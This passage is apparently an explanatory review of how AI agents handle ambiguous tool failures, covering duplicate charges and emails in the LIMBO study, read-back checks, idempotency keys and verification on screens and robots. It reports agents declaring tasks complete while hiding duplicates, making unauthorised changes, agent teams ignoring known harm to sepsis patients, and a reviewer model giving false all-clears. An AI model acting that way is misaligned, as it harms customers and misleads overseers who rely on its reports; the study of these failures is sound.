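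Where the request had never run, the agents completed the task in 99 percent of runs and caused duplicates in 0.6 percent, so their low duplicate rates did not come from doing less. They caused no duplicates in runs without a fault. The results were also fairly stable. Li ran 868 cases twice, and in 96 percent of them either both runs produced a duplicate or neither did.

Agents showed no sign of taking more care when a mistake would be permanent. After an unclear failure, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, in 9.6 percent of runs without checking whether the first attempt had worked. The rate for reversible actions was 6.3 percent, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

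### Instructions and harnesses

Few users end a request by asking for every action to happen exactly once. Li removed that instruction and reran six of the models on the same cases. Where a read-back could show whether an action had worked, the duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 percent. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29 to 51 percent, while the stronger ones went from 4 to 7 percent. After late commits, the rate across all six models rose from 58 to 71 percent. It barely changed for redelivery, where the agent doesn't decide to repeat anything. The 0.5 percent rate for lost acknowledgements therefore describes strong models that were told to perform each action exactly once.

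More detailed advice had little effect on strong models. Li added reliability rules to the general instructions of four models, telling them that a timeout does not mean failure, that they should look before repeating an action, and that they should ask a person or report uncertainty if they could not confirm the outcome. Across all faults, the duplicate rate rose from 20 to 22 percent for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 23 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and fell from 26 to 23 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It fell from 40 to 32 percent for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four. The strong models already looked before retrying, so most of their remaining duplicates came from faults that looking could not resolve.

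Asking the models to think step by step about each error did not help either. The duplicate rate went from 26 to 29 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 40 to 42 percent for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Rewording the general instructions changed the rate by at most one percentage point. A warning on each tool that its action was not idempotent made no real difference, with 24 percent against 22. But when Li deleted the statements about how long a new record takes to appear in searches, duplicates rose from 22 to 34 percent. Knowing how a particular service behaved seems to have helped the agents more than a general reminder to be careful.

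Duplicate rates varied little between harnesses. Li ran the same tasks in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the rates were 27, 29 and 30 percent, compared with 26 percent for the bare loop with the same models. The rates are similar partly because Li gave all three harnesses the same opening instructions and, where possible, limited them to LIMBO's tools. The result also does not cover harnesses that silently retry failed calls. In a separate experiment, silent retries caused many more duplicates.

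### What agents reported afterwards

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as complete in 90 percent of them, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain. A manager reading these reports would have no reason to look for a second charge or a second email.

Most of these agents were mistaken, and there was little sign that they tried to conceal anything. Li's rates imply that about 85 percent of the duplicates came from late commits and redelivery. After a redelivery, the agent had seen only a success reply, so its report was wrong but reasonable. After a late commit, the agent had seen a timeout and an empty search, and it could have mentioned that the first request might still go through. The closing report had a field for this, but the agents seldom used it.

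### Agents that neither checked nor retried

Sun's results look much worse than Li's. As Li summarises them, five models faced 81 kinds of software engineering task and retried blindly about half the time when they could neither query the action's status nor send a stable label with it. LIMBO's agents could usually check, and their instructions warned them against duplicates, which probably explains much of the gap. The models also differed. An agent that cannot check can only guess, ask or stop, so its blind retries do not show that it would ignore a status query if it had one.

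*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. It tested fifteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on tasks such as booking a train, refunding an order and posting invoices. In twelve tasks, the first attempt at a key operation returned a status such as "submitted", "pending" or "processing", with a note that the result was not yet confirmed. Each model did each task twice, once where the operation had taken effect and once where it had not. Both times, the agent could check whether it had, for example by listing the traveller's bookings.

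The models completed 67 of 180 runs when the reply was unclear but the operation had taken effect, nearly as many as the 70 of 180 they completed with ordinary replies. They completed only 14 of 180 when the reply was unclear and the operation had not taken effect. If Zhu and colleagues had tested only the first case, the unclear reply would have seemed almost harmless.

The agent attempted the operation and received the unclear reply in 310 runs. In 63 of them, it first looked up the state of the thing it had acted on. In 12 it repeated the operation first, and in the remaining 235 it did neither successfully. The agent submitted its work as finished in nearly all of those 235 runs. It had reached the goal in 52 of the 119 where the operation had worked, and in none of the 116 where it had not.

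Weak models account for part of this. Three of the fifteen completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, and one often wrote its tool calls in a format that the software could not read. But the two best models had the same trouble. Each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with ordinary replies, but with unclear replies one completed only 11 of 24 runs and the other 12. Zhu and colleagues devised the count of follow-up actions after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a description of these runs than as a test of a prediction.

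These agents may have accepted the first attempt because "submitted" sounds like success, whereas Sun's agents often repeated theirs after a timeout, which looks like a failure. Both groups drew a conclusion from a reply that doesn't show whether the action took effect. When an agent wrongly assumes success, it closes the case and the customer never gets the refund they were due. That agent would still get a perfect score on a test that counts only duplicates.

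### Extra actions in tasks that succeeded

An agent can complete its task and still change something that nobody asked it to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. Its measure of collateral damage is a difference between sets:

*CD = W \ (A<sub>explicit</sub> ∪ A<sub>implicit</sub>)*

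Here *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A<sub>explicit</sub>* contains those the user authorised, and *A<sub>implicit</sub>* contains a few bookkeeping changes that necessarily go with them. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment counts as collateral damage. A grader that checks only whether the agent sent the reply would pass the run.

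Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2 percent of 2,211 runs, but 12.8 percent of the runs that reached it also contained an unauthorised change. These runs include 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one is meant, so any change counts as unauthorised, and the goal counts as met whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, where an agent can fail to reach the goal, 4.1 percent of the runs that reached it contained an unauthorised change.

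Success rates did not reliably predict this behaviour. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 87.6 and 88.1 percent of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9 and 7.5 percent, respectively. Overall, about half of the runs with collateral damage included a change that people outside the organisation could see.

SABench's measure compares sets, so it would miss most of the duplicates in LIMBO. It would count two identical replies to the same email as one authorised change, while LIMBO's ledger counts both. A postcondition that checks only for one required effect would miss the unwanted comment on the ticket, so a thorough check has to establish how many times the intended effect occurred and what else changed.

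### From test results to deployed agents

Almost every run in LIMBO contains a fault, which real work does not. Its duplicate rates show what happens after a fault has occurred. To estimate the number of duplicates in deployment, a company would also need to know how often each fault occurs:

*D = N × Σ<sub>f</sub> p<sub>f</sub> d<sub>f</sub>*

*D* is the expected number of runs of an action that end in a duplicate, *N* is the number of actions, *p<sub>f</sub>* is the chance that an action meets fault *f*, and *d<sub>f</sub>* is the duplicate rate after that fault. Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions and that one in 10,000 loses its acknowledgement, for a total of 100 faults. These would lead to an average of 0.5 duplicates at the strongest models' rate of 0.5 percent, and 18 at the weaker models' rate of 18 percent. If the network instead delivered one request in 10,000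 twice, even the strongest models would produce an average of 74 duplicates, at their rate of 74 percent. The fault frequencies here are invented, because Li's study measures only *d<sub>f</sub>*. A company would have to get *p<sub>f</sub>* from its own records, which may not show redeliveries.

Trofimov and Novikov avoided the problem of artificial faults by studying errors that agents made themselves. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications in which agents act by writing short programs. One program might add an item to a cart, save an address and place an order. If placing the order fails, the first two steps have already taken effect, but the agent sees only an error. It usually rewrites the program and runs it again.

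In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 programs that had failed after at least one attempted change, and in 70.6 percent of these cases the agent issued the same changes again. Many such repeats do no harm. To estimate how many did, they examined a sample of 200 failures and compared the databases with the task. Where they could confirm that the program had partly run, they estimated that 24.6 percent of recoveries violated the task, with an uncertainty range of 15.6 to 34.4 percent. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The agents almost never repaired the damage.

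The confirmed cases, scaled up to all recorded runs, amount to about two harmful recoveries per hundred runs. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample contained more harmful recoveries in which the databases did not confirm the partial run. The estimate of two per hundred is far below the one in four that follows a confirmed failure, because it counts all runs rather than only those in which something went wrong.

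These figures probably overstate the problem for current models. Most of the recorded failures came from models released before 2025, which had a harmful recovery rate of 30 percent, compared with 15 percent for later models. But most of the later cases came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and only 9 of the 200 sampled failures involved models from 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping application. The study therefore shows that harmful repeats happen without any artificial fault, but it gives little evidence of how often a strong current model would cause them.

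LIMBO tests newer models, but in a simpler environment. Its services are simulated, although they follow the documented behaviour of real ones, and its operator always answers truthfully in the main experiment. Only two of its eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accept an idempotency key, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. A company could expect far fewer duplicates after redelivery than the test's 74 percent if all its services accepted keys, and more if none did.

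The tasks are also short. If an agent has the same independent chance *q* of causing a duplicate each time it meets a fault, its chance of causing at least one over *n* faults is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 0.5 percent, this is 39 percent after 100 lost acknowledgements, so an agent that works for months could cause duplicates even if it almost always checks. Real faults may also occur together, for example during an outage, and a long task gives the agent more time to lose track of what it has already done. LIMBO's longest template has about ten actions, which is too few to measure how often agents lose track in long tasks.

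The results for individual models are also imprecise, because there were only twelve templates. GPT-6 Astra caused no duplicates when a read-back could show whether the action had worked, but Li's 95 percent interval extends to 9 percent. After late commits, its duplicate rate was 25 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 42 percent. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the newest models is far too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the order among the strongest models could easily change with a different set of tasks.

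## How can an agent check what its action did?

In LIMBO, the agents that avoided duplicates after a timeout mostly did so by looking for the action's effect before retrying. Looking helps only if the agent knows what it should find and what was there before, so a careful check begins before the action. The table applies the six steps of this check to two requests that time out, the 120-dollar charge and a request that should add ten rows to a database table.

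| Step | Charge of 120 dollars | Batch of ten rows |
|---|---|---|
| Write the postcondition | The invoice has exactly one charge, for 120 dollars, and its status is "paid" | The table contains each of the ten rows exactly once, with the right values |
| Record the prior state | The invoice is open and has no charge; the customer has two older charges | The table has 200 rows, none of them from this batch |
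| Act | Send one charge request | Send one request with all ten rows |
| Read back | List the customer's charges and look up the invoice | Query the table for each of the ten rows and count all its rows |
| Compare | There is one new charge of 120 dollars for this invoice, but the invoice is still open | Rows 1 to 5 are there once each, rows 6 to 10 are missing, and the table has 205 rows |
| Conclude | The charge is done; the status change is not done | Five rows are done; five are not done |

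The agent should now mark the invoice as paid without charging the customer again, and send only rows 6 to 10. Both conclusions assume that the first request has stopped running, which the agent cannot confirm with a read-back.

The agent also needs a third possible conclusion, "unknown". If the list of charges fails to load, the agent has learned nothing about the charge, and an agent that can only choose between "done" and "not done" must guess. For this reason, Mansoor and colleagues designed their checking software to return true, false or unknown.

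Mansoor and colleagues point out that software cannot infer the postcondition from the request alone, so someone has to supply it, which takes some engineering work for each new kind of task. The postcondition should be written before the action, because an agent that writes it afterwards may fit it to whatever it finds.

An agent needs to know the state before it acts because the effect of its action may look like something that was already there. If the customer pays 120 dollars every month, a search for a charge of that amount will find last month's, and the agent will report an unpaid invoice as paid. Reading the state first can also show that the action is unnecessary or impossible. Before each action, the robot system in *PLanAR* (2026) checks that the conditions for the action hold, and afterwards it takes new pictures to see whether the expected effects have appeared.

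### Why finding a record is not enough

Suppose an agent sends a batch of ten rows, only the first five are written, and the agent checks the batch by looking for a single row. If it looks for row 1, it finds that row and moves on with five rows missing. If it looks for row 10, it finds nothing and resends the whole batch, which duplicates rows 1 to 5. LIMBO includes batches that stop halfway like this, and four models that Li tested created duplicates in 25 percent of them.

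A full comparison needs three collections of records: *B*, the records before the action; *A*, the records afterwards; and *R*, the records that the action should have added. If identical records count separately, then

*missing = R − (A − B)*

*extra = (A − B) − R*

*lost = B − A*

An action that should only add records is done when *missing*, *extra* and *lost* are all empty. After the agent resends the whole batch, *missing* is empty, but *extra* contains the second copies of rows 1 to 5. *Lost* shows damage to things the agent was not supposed to touch. Comparing the files' contents would have put 882 of the 883 renamed images in *lost*.

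LIMBO's refund task shows why the agent has to look for unintended changes. If the agent refunds the original charge instead of the duplicate, a check for "one refund on this account" will pass. The agent has to compare each charge with its earlier state to see which one it refunded.

On a busy system, other people and programs also change records between the two readings, so an extra row may not have come from the agent. The agent can compare only the records that its request could have affected, or look up who created each one. But if it compares too few records, it will miss damage to the others, as Trofimov and Novikov did when their database copies left out the tables that an agent had changed.

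### When the read-back is out of date

If the agent reads the state back and sees the effect, it can usually rely on that result. It should treat an empty result as "unknown" until the service's documented lag has passed. After that, an empty result is evidence that the action never took effect.

Li measured how often agents repeated an action that had already worked, in runs where the reply was lost and the agent read back the result before deciding whether to retry. Agents repeated the action in 13.4 percent of these runs when the read could be out of date, and in 0.8 percent when it was always current.

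Agents were less likely to duplicate an action when they had no way to check it. Across all faults in which the service carried out at least part of the request, the stronger models duplicated 28 percent of unsafe-to-repeat actions when they could read up-to-date state, 31 percent when the reads lagged, and 13 percent when they could not check. The first two rates are so high because they include late commits, where every early read comes back empty. When the models had no way to check, they asked the simulated operator in 87 percent of runs.

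Li concludes that a read path that cannot show recent effects is worse than no read path, because agents trust it when they should ask someone. That conclusion depends on having somebody reliable to ask. LIMBO's operator knows the truth and answers in 15 simulated minutes, which few companies could promise overnight.

### Software that checks before each retry

Mansoor and colleagues moved the check from the model to a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. The wrapper sends the request and passes on any reply that reports success or a definite failure. After an ambiguous reply, it waits and tests the postcondition. If the postcondition holds, the wrapper reports success. If not, it sends the request again with the same idempotency key. If the result is unknown, it checks again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

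Tests of the wrapper used one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task. Twenty percent of 25 runs is five, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 39 percent, but the reductions are too large to be chance.

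The cause of these results is less clear. The comparison agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the study compares an agent that had both checks and keys with one that was not allowed to use either. Many current models would have checked without a wrapper, so a company that adds one to such a model should expect a much smaller benefit.

A separate experiment on the customer task tested checking without retrying. The agent that only retried succeeded in about 58 percent of runs and caused duplicates in 42 percent. The agent that only checked succeeded in 80 percent and caused duplicates in 20 percent, while the agent that did both succeeded in 72 percent and caused duplicates in 28 percent. Checking alone did at least as well as checking followed by a retry, probably because most of the simulated faults occurred after the service had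 started or finished the work. Where requests often fail to arrive, an agent that never retries would leave much more work undone.

After sending the last permitted request, the printed algorithm also reports failure without reading the reply or testing the postcondition. Suppose that, with the one retry allowed in the experiments, a charge times out, the check finds no charge, and the second request succeeds. The algorithm would still report that the charge failed, and the agent might then send a third request. The program that ran the experiments may differ from the printed version. The printed algorithm also accepts every success reply unchecked, so it would miss a batch that stopped halfway but returned the ordinary success code.

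Li rebuilt this kind of wrapper and tested it on four models. Exactly-once success rose from 59 to 62 percent for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest model, and changed by at most one point for the other three. A more elaborate layer, called the guard, also attaches idempotency keys where the service accepts them, reads again after the documented lag, blocks repeats that it cannot check, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the guard, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash reached 76 percent, about level with the strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 74 to 76.

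The guard slightly lowered GPT-6 Sol's success rate, from 79 to 76 percent. After a late commit, the model received notes saying that the guard would check before any identical retry. The model then asked the operator in only 3 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent without the guard, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. The promised check seems to have made the model less cautious, even though it could not detect a request still in flight.

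### Checking on a screen

Some programs offer no way to query their records. An agent that clicks and types in a graphical interface may be able to check the result of its action only by looking at the screen.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, built an agent for phone apps that writes down the change it expects from each action. At the next step, it compares the new screen with that expectation and answers either "success" or "no change". The agent has a postcondition before it acts, but its two answers don't cover a wrong page or a half-finished change. Its training treats a failed action as one that leaves the screen as it was. This assumption is risky for payments, because the screen can also stay the same when the agent presses "Pay" and the charge goes through but the confirmation page never loads.

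Other systems report more than success or failure. The robot checker in *NovaPlan* (2026) distinguishes an action that changed nothing from one that changed the wrong thing. The robot may need to repair a wrong change before trying again. The step checker in *EchoPath* (2026) can label a step "succeeded", "progressed", "pending" or "blocked", so a file that is still downloading doesn't have to count as a success or a failure.

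*VLAA-GUI* (2026) lists the evidence to look for after each kind of action. A switched setting should have a new label, and an export should produce a new file in the folder, a success message or a changed title bar. If the agent sees no change, it waits a second and looks again before repeating anything. A new file is better evidence than a success message, which is only another form of the program's own reply. The file is the actual effect of the export, although it may be incomplete.

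Comparing two screenshots is hard because a desktop screen is large and a change may be as small as a moved cursor. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, examined a system in which a model checks every step by comparing the screens before and after it. Of 223 failed tasks, they attributed 61 to the checker's wrong verdicts. The checker misread what changed on the screen in 43 of these, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

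One method separates describing what changed on the screen from judging whether the action worked. Ordinary image-comparison software marks the regions that changed, and a model describes each one. At this stage, the model is given the location of the agent's click but not the intended result. It discards irrelevant changes, such as a clock advancing, and only then receives the intended result and judges whether the action achieved it. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, this method raised the average success rate across four models by about six percentage points.

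Variations tested on one of the models suggest why. When Ma and colleagues revealed the intended result during the description stage, task success fell from 44.8 to 43.5 percent. The drop is small but consistent with a model tending to see what it is looking for. When they removed the screenshots from the final stage, leaving only the written descriptions, success fell to 34.3 percent, below the ordinary checker's 37.9 percent. A checker should therefore see the evidence itself as well as a summary of it.

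Where possible, an agent can check its action without relying on the screen. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent from Huawei that can read a saved document from disk, since the file may differ from what the program displays. After each click or keystroke in a named window, the agent also gets a new screenshot of the window and a mark showing only that the input reached its target. The model has to judge from the screenshot whether the input had the intended effect.

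The agent scored 93.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4 percent for Anthropic's own agent using the same model, Claude Opus 5. The checks should not be credited with that difference. When Yu and colleagues removed the automatic pictures, the marks and a safeguard on the target window, the agent lost two of 49 tasks, and neither loss came from a missing check. The model requested pictures itself instead, 195 times in the image-editing tasks, up from 61.

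One of the two lost tasks shows a different problem. The user had asked for uppercase text to be made lowercase. The agent converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, then read the saved file and confirmed the change, but the expected answer had every letter in lowercase. The read-back was accurate, but the agent checked its work against its own misunderstanding of the request.

### Checking what a robot did

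A robot's equivalent of a reply is its own success signal, which often comes from sensors in its joints. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot performing two tasks and collected 500 attempts at each that this signal had marked as successful. The signal was wrong in 48 percent of attempts to pass a cube from one arm to the other and 32 percent of attempts to insert a peg. Bedi caused failures by shifting the objects and varying their friction, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

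In the experiment, the type of evidence a detector used could affect how many false successes it found. In the peg task, a detector that used joint movements found 65 percent of false successes, and one that used the final camera image found 94 percent. In the cube task, both found nearly all of them. Bedi warns that the joint detector relied on tiny differences that noise in a real robot's sensors would hide, so the camera's advantage is probably larger in practice.

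A camera still needs something to interpret its pictures. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 vision models whether each of 2,197 recorded robot attempts had succeeded. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it recognised. Guessing would score 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact. The models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and more reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the picture to the relevant part raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

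Newer models may do somewhat better. In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether a robot had finished a step in 82.5 percent of 80 questions. The robot system also uses direct measurements, so it doesn't need the model's judgment when sensors show that the gripper has lost its hold.

Even a fairly accurate checker can cause many needless repeats. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, and its checker correctly labels 77 percent of successes and 77 percent of failures. The checker will catch about 8 of the 10 failures, but it will also label about 21 of the 90 successes as failures, so roughly three quarters of its "failed" verdicts will be wrong. A robot that reaches again for a cup it already holds loses a few seconds, but an agent that retried payments based on such verdicts would charge about 21 customers twice.

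### Who should check

The agent that acted can run the check itself. It already has the goal and can adapt the check to the situation, but it may repeat its own misunderstanding, as it did with the uppercase text. Separate code applies the same postcondition every time and can wait out a documented lag. But if whoever wrote it forgot to count the welcome messages, the code will always miss the extra ones. Code is best suited to charges and database rows, where someone can state the postcondition exactly.

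A second model can assess what a screen or room looks like when code cannot, but it adds little if it relies on the first model's account of what happened. The checker in *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026), another robot system, uses the acting model's stated intention only as a hint and bases its decision on observations made before and after the action. Code and a model could both check an important action, with code counting the charges and the model reading the customer's complaint.

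Using more agents does not necessarily mean that their work is checked more. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With two of the other four models, the gap was five points or less.

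Most programmers in the teams kept to their own part of the program. Teams with Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across all the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the whole program reduced it to 18 points, adding whether anyone had noticed the harm reduced it to 17, and adding whether anyone had tried to fix it reduced it to 4. Less testing accounts for about a quarter of the gap, and failure to act on a known problem accounts for more than half.

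These shares depend partly on the order in which the analysis adds the three behaviours. A model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with one programmer who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. The experiment was about testing a program, but dividing work the same way could also leave a payment unchecked. If one agent sends charges, another updates invoices and a third emails customers, each can confirm its own step while none of them checks the customer's account. One of them should read back the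 final result and have the authority to correct it.

An agent assigned to check others can also skip its work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to review sixteen teammates' logs for misconduct. The model Argon wrongly gave the all-clear in 6 percent of runs, while the models Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time. The harness can record which logs a reviewer opens, so a company does not have to rely on the reviewer's claim that it read them all.

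## When can checking not settle it, and what makes a repeat safe?

An agent can look through a customer's charges, find none, send the charge again and still take the money twice if the first request was delayed rather than lost. The table shows the 120-dollar charge over a minute and a half. The agent sees the same replies in every column.

| Time | What the agent does and sees | Dollars paid if the first request got lost | Dollars paid if it is late | Dollars paid if it is late and both requests carry the same idempotency key |
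|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Sends the charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0:30 | Gets a timeout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0:40 | Lists the charges and finds none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0:45 | Sends the charge again and gets a success reply | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1:30 | Has moved on to its next task | 120 | 240 | 120 |

Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent the 240-dollar double payment. Suppose the service accepts no keys. Any agent that always finishes the job within some time *T* after the timeout when the first request was lost must send the request again within that time. Now suppose the first request is only late and takes effect at a time *δ* after the timeout. Until that effect becomes visible, the agent gets the same replies and reads as if the request had been lost, so it sends the request again. When the first request then takes effect, the customer has paid twice. The proof covers every *δ* greater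 than *T* + λ, where λ is the lag before a change appears in reads.

The proof makes no assumption about how capable the agent is, so it also applies to better models. Retrying only some of the time doesn't avoid the problem either. By the same reasoning, an agent that finishes the job in 80 percent of cases where the request got lost will charge twice in at least 80 percent of cases where the request arrives late enough.

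### How long to wait

The proof fails if the service guarantees that no request can take effect after a time limit Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ before it reads, and an empty result shows that the request has not taken effect and never will. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li, and none of the simulated services in LIMBO do.

Agents that waited on their own initiative usually timed the wait from the wrong moment. In 123 of the runs with a late commit, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the action, and all of them ended in a duplicate. Nearly all involved services with slow reads. The agents waited out the documented lag starting from the error message, but the lag begins only when the request takes effect. If a post goes live 90 seconds after the request and takes another three minutes to appear in the list, the agent has to wait four and a half minutes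 after the request.

Li then tested waiting as a fixed rule. A layer in the harness held back any identical repeat until a set time plus the documented lag had passed since the original request. It then read the state and let the repeat through only if the effect was missing. The table gives the results for both of LIMBO's kinds of late commit, with average times in simulated minutes.

| Method | Exactly-once success with a 90-second delay (%) | Minutes per run | Exactly-once success with a delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours (%) | Minutes per run |
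|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39 | 2.9 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43 | 3.2 | 42 | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99 | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99 | 6.2 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | – | – | 71 | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | – | 84 | 49.9 |
| Every action accepts a key | 91 | 0.9 | 92 | 0.9 |

When the delay is short and known, waiting works very well, and in this test it even beat keys as the agents used them. With variable delays it becomes expensive. Li drew these delays log-uniformly, so the chance that a wait of Δ seconds is long enough is

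*P(δ ≤ Δ) = ln(Δ/40) / ln(7200/40)*

Each doubling of the wait therefore covers about another 13 percent of late requests, whether it adds one minute or thirty. The one-hour wait was long enough for 82 percent of the delays drawn, and in the remaining cases every repeat became a duplicate. Waiting two hours would have covered them all, but only because Li's distribution stops there, and delays in a real service may have no such limit.

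Li also simulated a checker that could see requests in flight, so it waited exactly as long as necessary. It reached 99 percent with the variable delays but took 19.5 minutes per run.

### Repeating with the same key

Li's second result applies to services that accept idempotency keys. If a service performs the action for each key at most once, returns the original result for any repeat, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, an agent can keep sending the same request with the same key until it gets an answer. The action will then happen exactly once in all five hidden states.

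When every copy of a request carries the same key, at most one can take effect. The agent can therefore keep sending the request until the service confirms that one has, without finding out what happened to earlier copies. If the first request never ran, the repeat does the work. If it ran but the reply was lost, the service returns the stored result. If it is still in flight, whichever copy arrives first takes effect and the other does nothing. A half-finished batch resumes where it stopped, and if the network delivers a request twice, the service ignores the second copy.

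The guarantee does depend on the service answering eventually. If it goes down for good, the agent has to stop without knowing the outcome.

Few actions in LIMBO accept a key. To measure the effect of keys, Li added an optional key to every action that was unsafe to repeat, described it in the tool's documentation and changed nothing else. Across four models, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The next table breaks this down by fault. Its last column shows the results when the guard is also added, the software layer that attaches keys automatically and checks before repeats.

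| Fault | Duplicates with the original tools (%) | Duplicates with keys on every action (%) | Duplicates with keys and the guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action ran but the call timed out | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| The action ran but returned a server error | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Late commit | 61 | 9 | 7 |
| Half-finished batch | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 7 | 0 |

The agents attached a key in 98 percent of the runs with a fault, although nobody had told them to in the main instructions. The task did include a sentence requiring every action to happen exactly once, and Li did not repeat the experiment without it, so agents with less explicit instructions might use keys less often.

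### How a service keeps its keys

LIMBO's billing service follows the rules of Stripe, an online payments company. When a request reuses a key, the service returns the original charge if the details match and rejects the request if they differ. Without this comparison, an agent that accidentally reused the first customer's key for the second customer would get a success reply describing the first charge, and the second customer would never pay. Li cites guidance on idempotent requests from both Stripe and Amazon's cloud division.

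In conference slides for tool developers, Munjal shows the mechanism in a few lines of code. The service looks up the key and, if the key is already there, returns the stored result. Otherwise, it carries out the action, stores the result under the key and only then replies. Munjal also recommends saving the effect and the key in a single transaction, so that either both are recorded or neither is.

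*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) shows why the single transaction matters. It describes a service that logs decisions about agents' tool calls. The service saved the log entry first and the key afterwards. If the database stored the entry but its confirmation got lost, the service treated the attempt as failed and released the key, so a retry would have created a second entry. The researchers found this flaw by reading the code and never saw a duplicate, but the triggering event occurred once in their tests, when the database crashed just after saving an entry. Fixing the flaw would take one more database statement.

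Services also delete old keys. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, lets each service choose how long to keep them, as *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out in a study of payment software. The draft doesn't explain how a client should make sure that its own retries fit within that time. The condition itself is simple:

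*longest possible delay between two attempts < time for which the service keeps the key*

An agent can break this condition more easily than an ordinary retry loop. Suppose an agent's charge times out on Friday evening, it asks a manager what to do, and the manager approves a retry on Monday. If the service keeps keys for 24 hours, it will treat Monday's request as new and may charge the customer again. The agent should check whether Friday's charge went through before retrying.

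### How keys fail

In Li's tests with late commits, agents repeated actions with their original keys 432 times and caused no duplicates. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of the repeats became duplicates. A key added later cannot protect a request already sent without one. In the remaining two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and overwrite whatever key the model supplies on a retry.

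Software can also generate the wrong key. The wrapper designed by Mansoor and colleagues computes it as

*k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)*

A hash turns its inputs into a short label, which is always the same for the same inputs. The last input is the current time rounded to a window. The wrapper is safe if it computes the key once and reuses it, as Mansoor and colleagues specify. But if the model calls the tool again and the wrapper recomputes the key, the time may fall in the next window. With ten-minute windows, a charge sent at 9:59:50 and repeated at 10:00:20 gets two different keys. If the first attempt comes at a random moment, the chance of this is *d/B* for a retry after *d* seconds and a window of *B* seconds, or 5 percent here. The key would also change if a second agent took over the task or the model reworded an email before resending it.

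Leaving the time out of the key avoids the first problem but makes the tool more likely to treat two intended requests as one. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, builds the key from selected fields of the request. For 24 hours by default, the tool answers a matching request with the earlier result, which stops an agent from opening the same support ticket twice. But if a customer orders a 50-dollar gift card in the morning and intentionally orders another in the afternoon, the two requests may have identical fields. The second would then get a success reply but no card, and the agent would have no reason to suspect a problem.

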